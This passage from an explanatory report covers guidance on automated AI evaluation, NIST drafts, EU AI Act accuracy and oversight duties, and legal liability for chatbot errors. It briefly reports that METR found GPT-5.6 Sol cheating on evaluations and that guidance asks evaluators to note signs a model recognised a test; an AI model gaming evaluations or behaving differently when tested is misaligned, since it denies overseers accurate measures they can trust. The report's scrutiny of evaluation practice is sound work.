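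Official guidance increasingly calls for such details. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Under this guidance, evaluators should define what they are measuring, specify the scope, and acknowledge what they have excluded. They should report uncertainty, compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample, and record the model version and settings. They should also state whether the model's safeguards were on, and report any signs in its output that it recognised the test.

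The guidance also warns that automating a test can push evaluators towards what a machine can score easily, at the expense of what they wanted to know. A scope statement makes this easier to notice because it puts the claim tested next to what was not tested.

The network says that its guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still publish a result that a hospital manager or a member of parliament would misread. The guidance also leaves out several kinds of test, including attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the evaluation of AI agents among the network's open questions.

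The network's document builds on AI 800-2, the draft US guidance on benchmarks, which NIST published in January 2026 and took comments on until the end of March. The network was still citing the draft in July, and no final version appears to have followed. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

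NIST has since issued other drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments until October on a method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", opened another consultation in November. An organisation that cites any of these documents in a contract should name the version and date, because the final text may differ.

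Some evaluators already publish the limits of their results. NIST warned against reading too much into early results from its AI Technology Evaluation programme because the first version has few datasets and tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating meant that none of its time-horizon estimates for the model was robust. Each warning identifies a particular weakness, so a reader can use it alongside the result.

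### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this information compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that mark exams or sort job applications. Three of its articles are especially relevant:

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions for use that give the system's purpose, its tested and expected accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy |
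| 14 | Human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias |
| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, with the accuracy figures and the measures used stated in the instructions |

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

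The three articles cover much of a scope statement, but they don't explicitly require confidence intervals or a list of untested errors. A provider might therefore state an accuracy figure that is correct for its test set without telling customers which errors the test set omitted. A buyer can ask for the confidence intervals and the list in the contract. Many checks will also fall outside these rules, probably including a citation checker that an editor uses before publication.

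The international network notes that the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to show that their evaluation results are valid within the test, carry over to real conditions, and can be reproduced.

A disclaimer may also give an organisation less legal protection than it expects. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. The courts that penalised lawyers for filing invented citations likewise treated verification as the lawyers' professional duty. A scope statement would have left that duty in place but could have shown the lawyers what they still had to verify.
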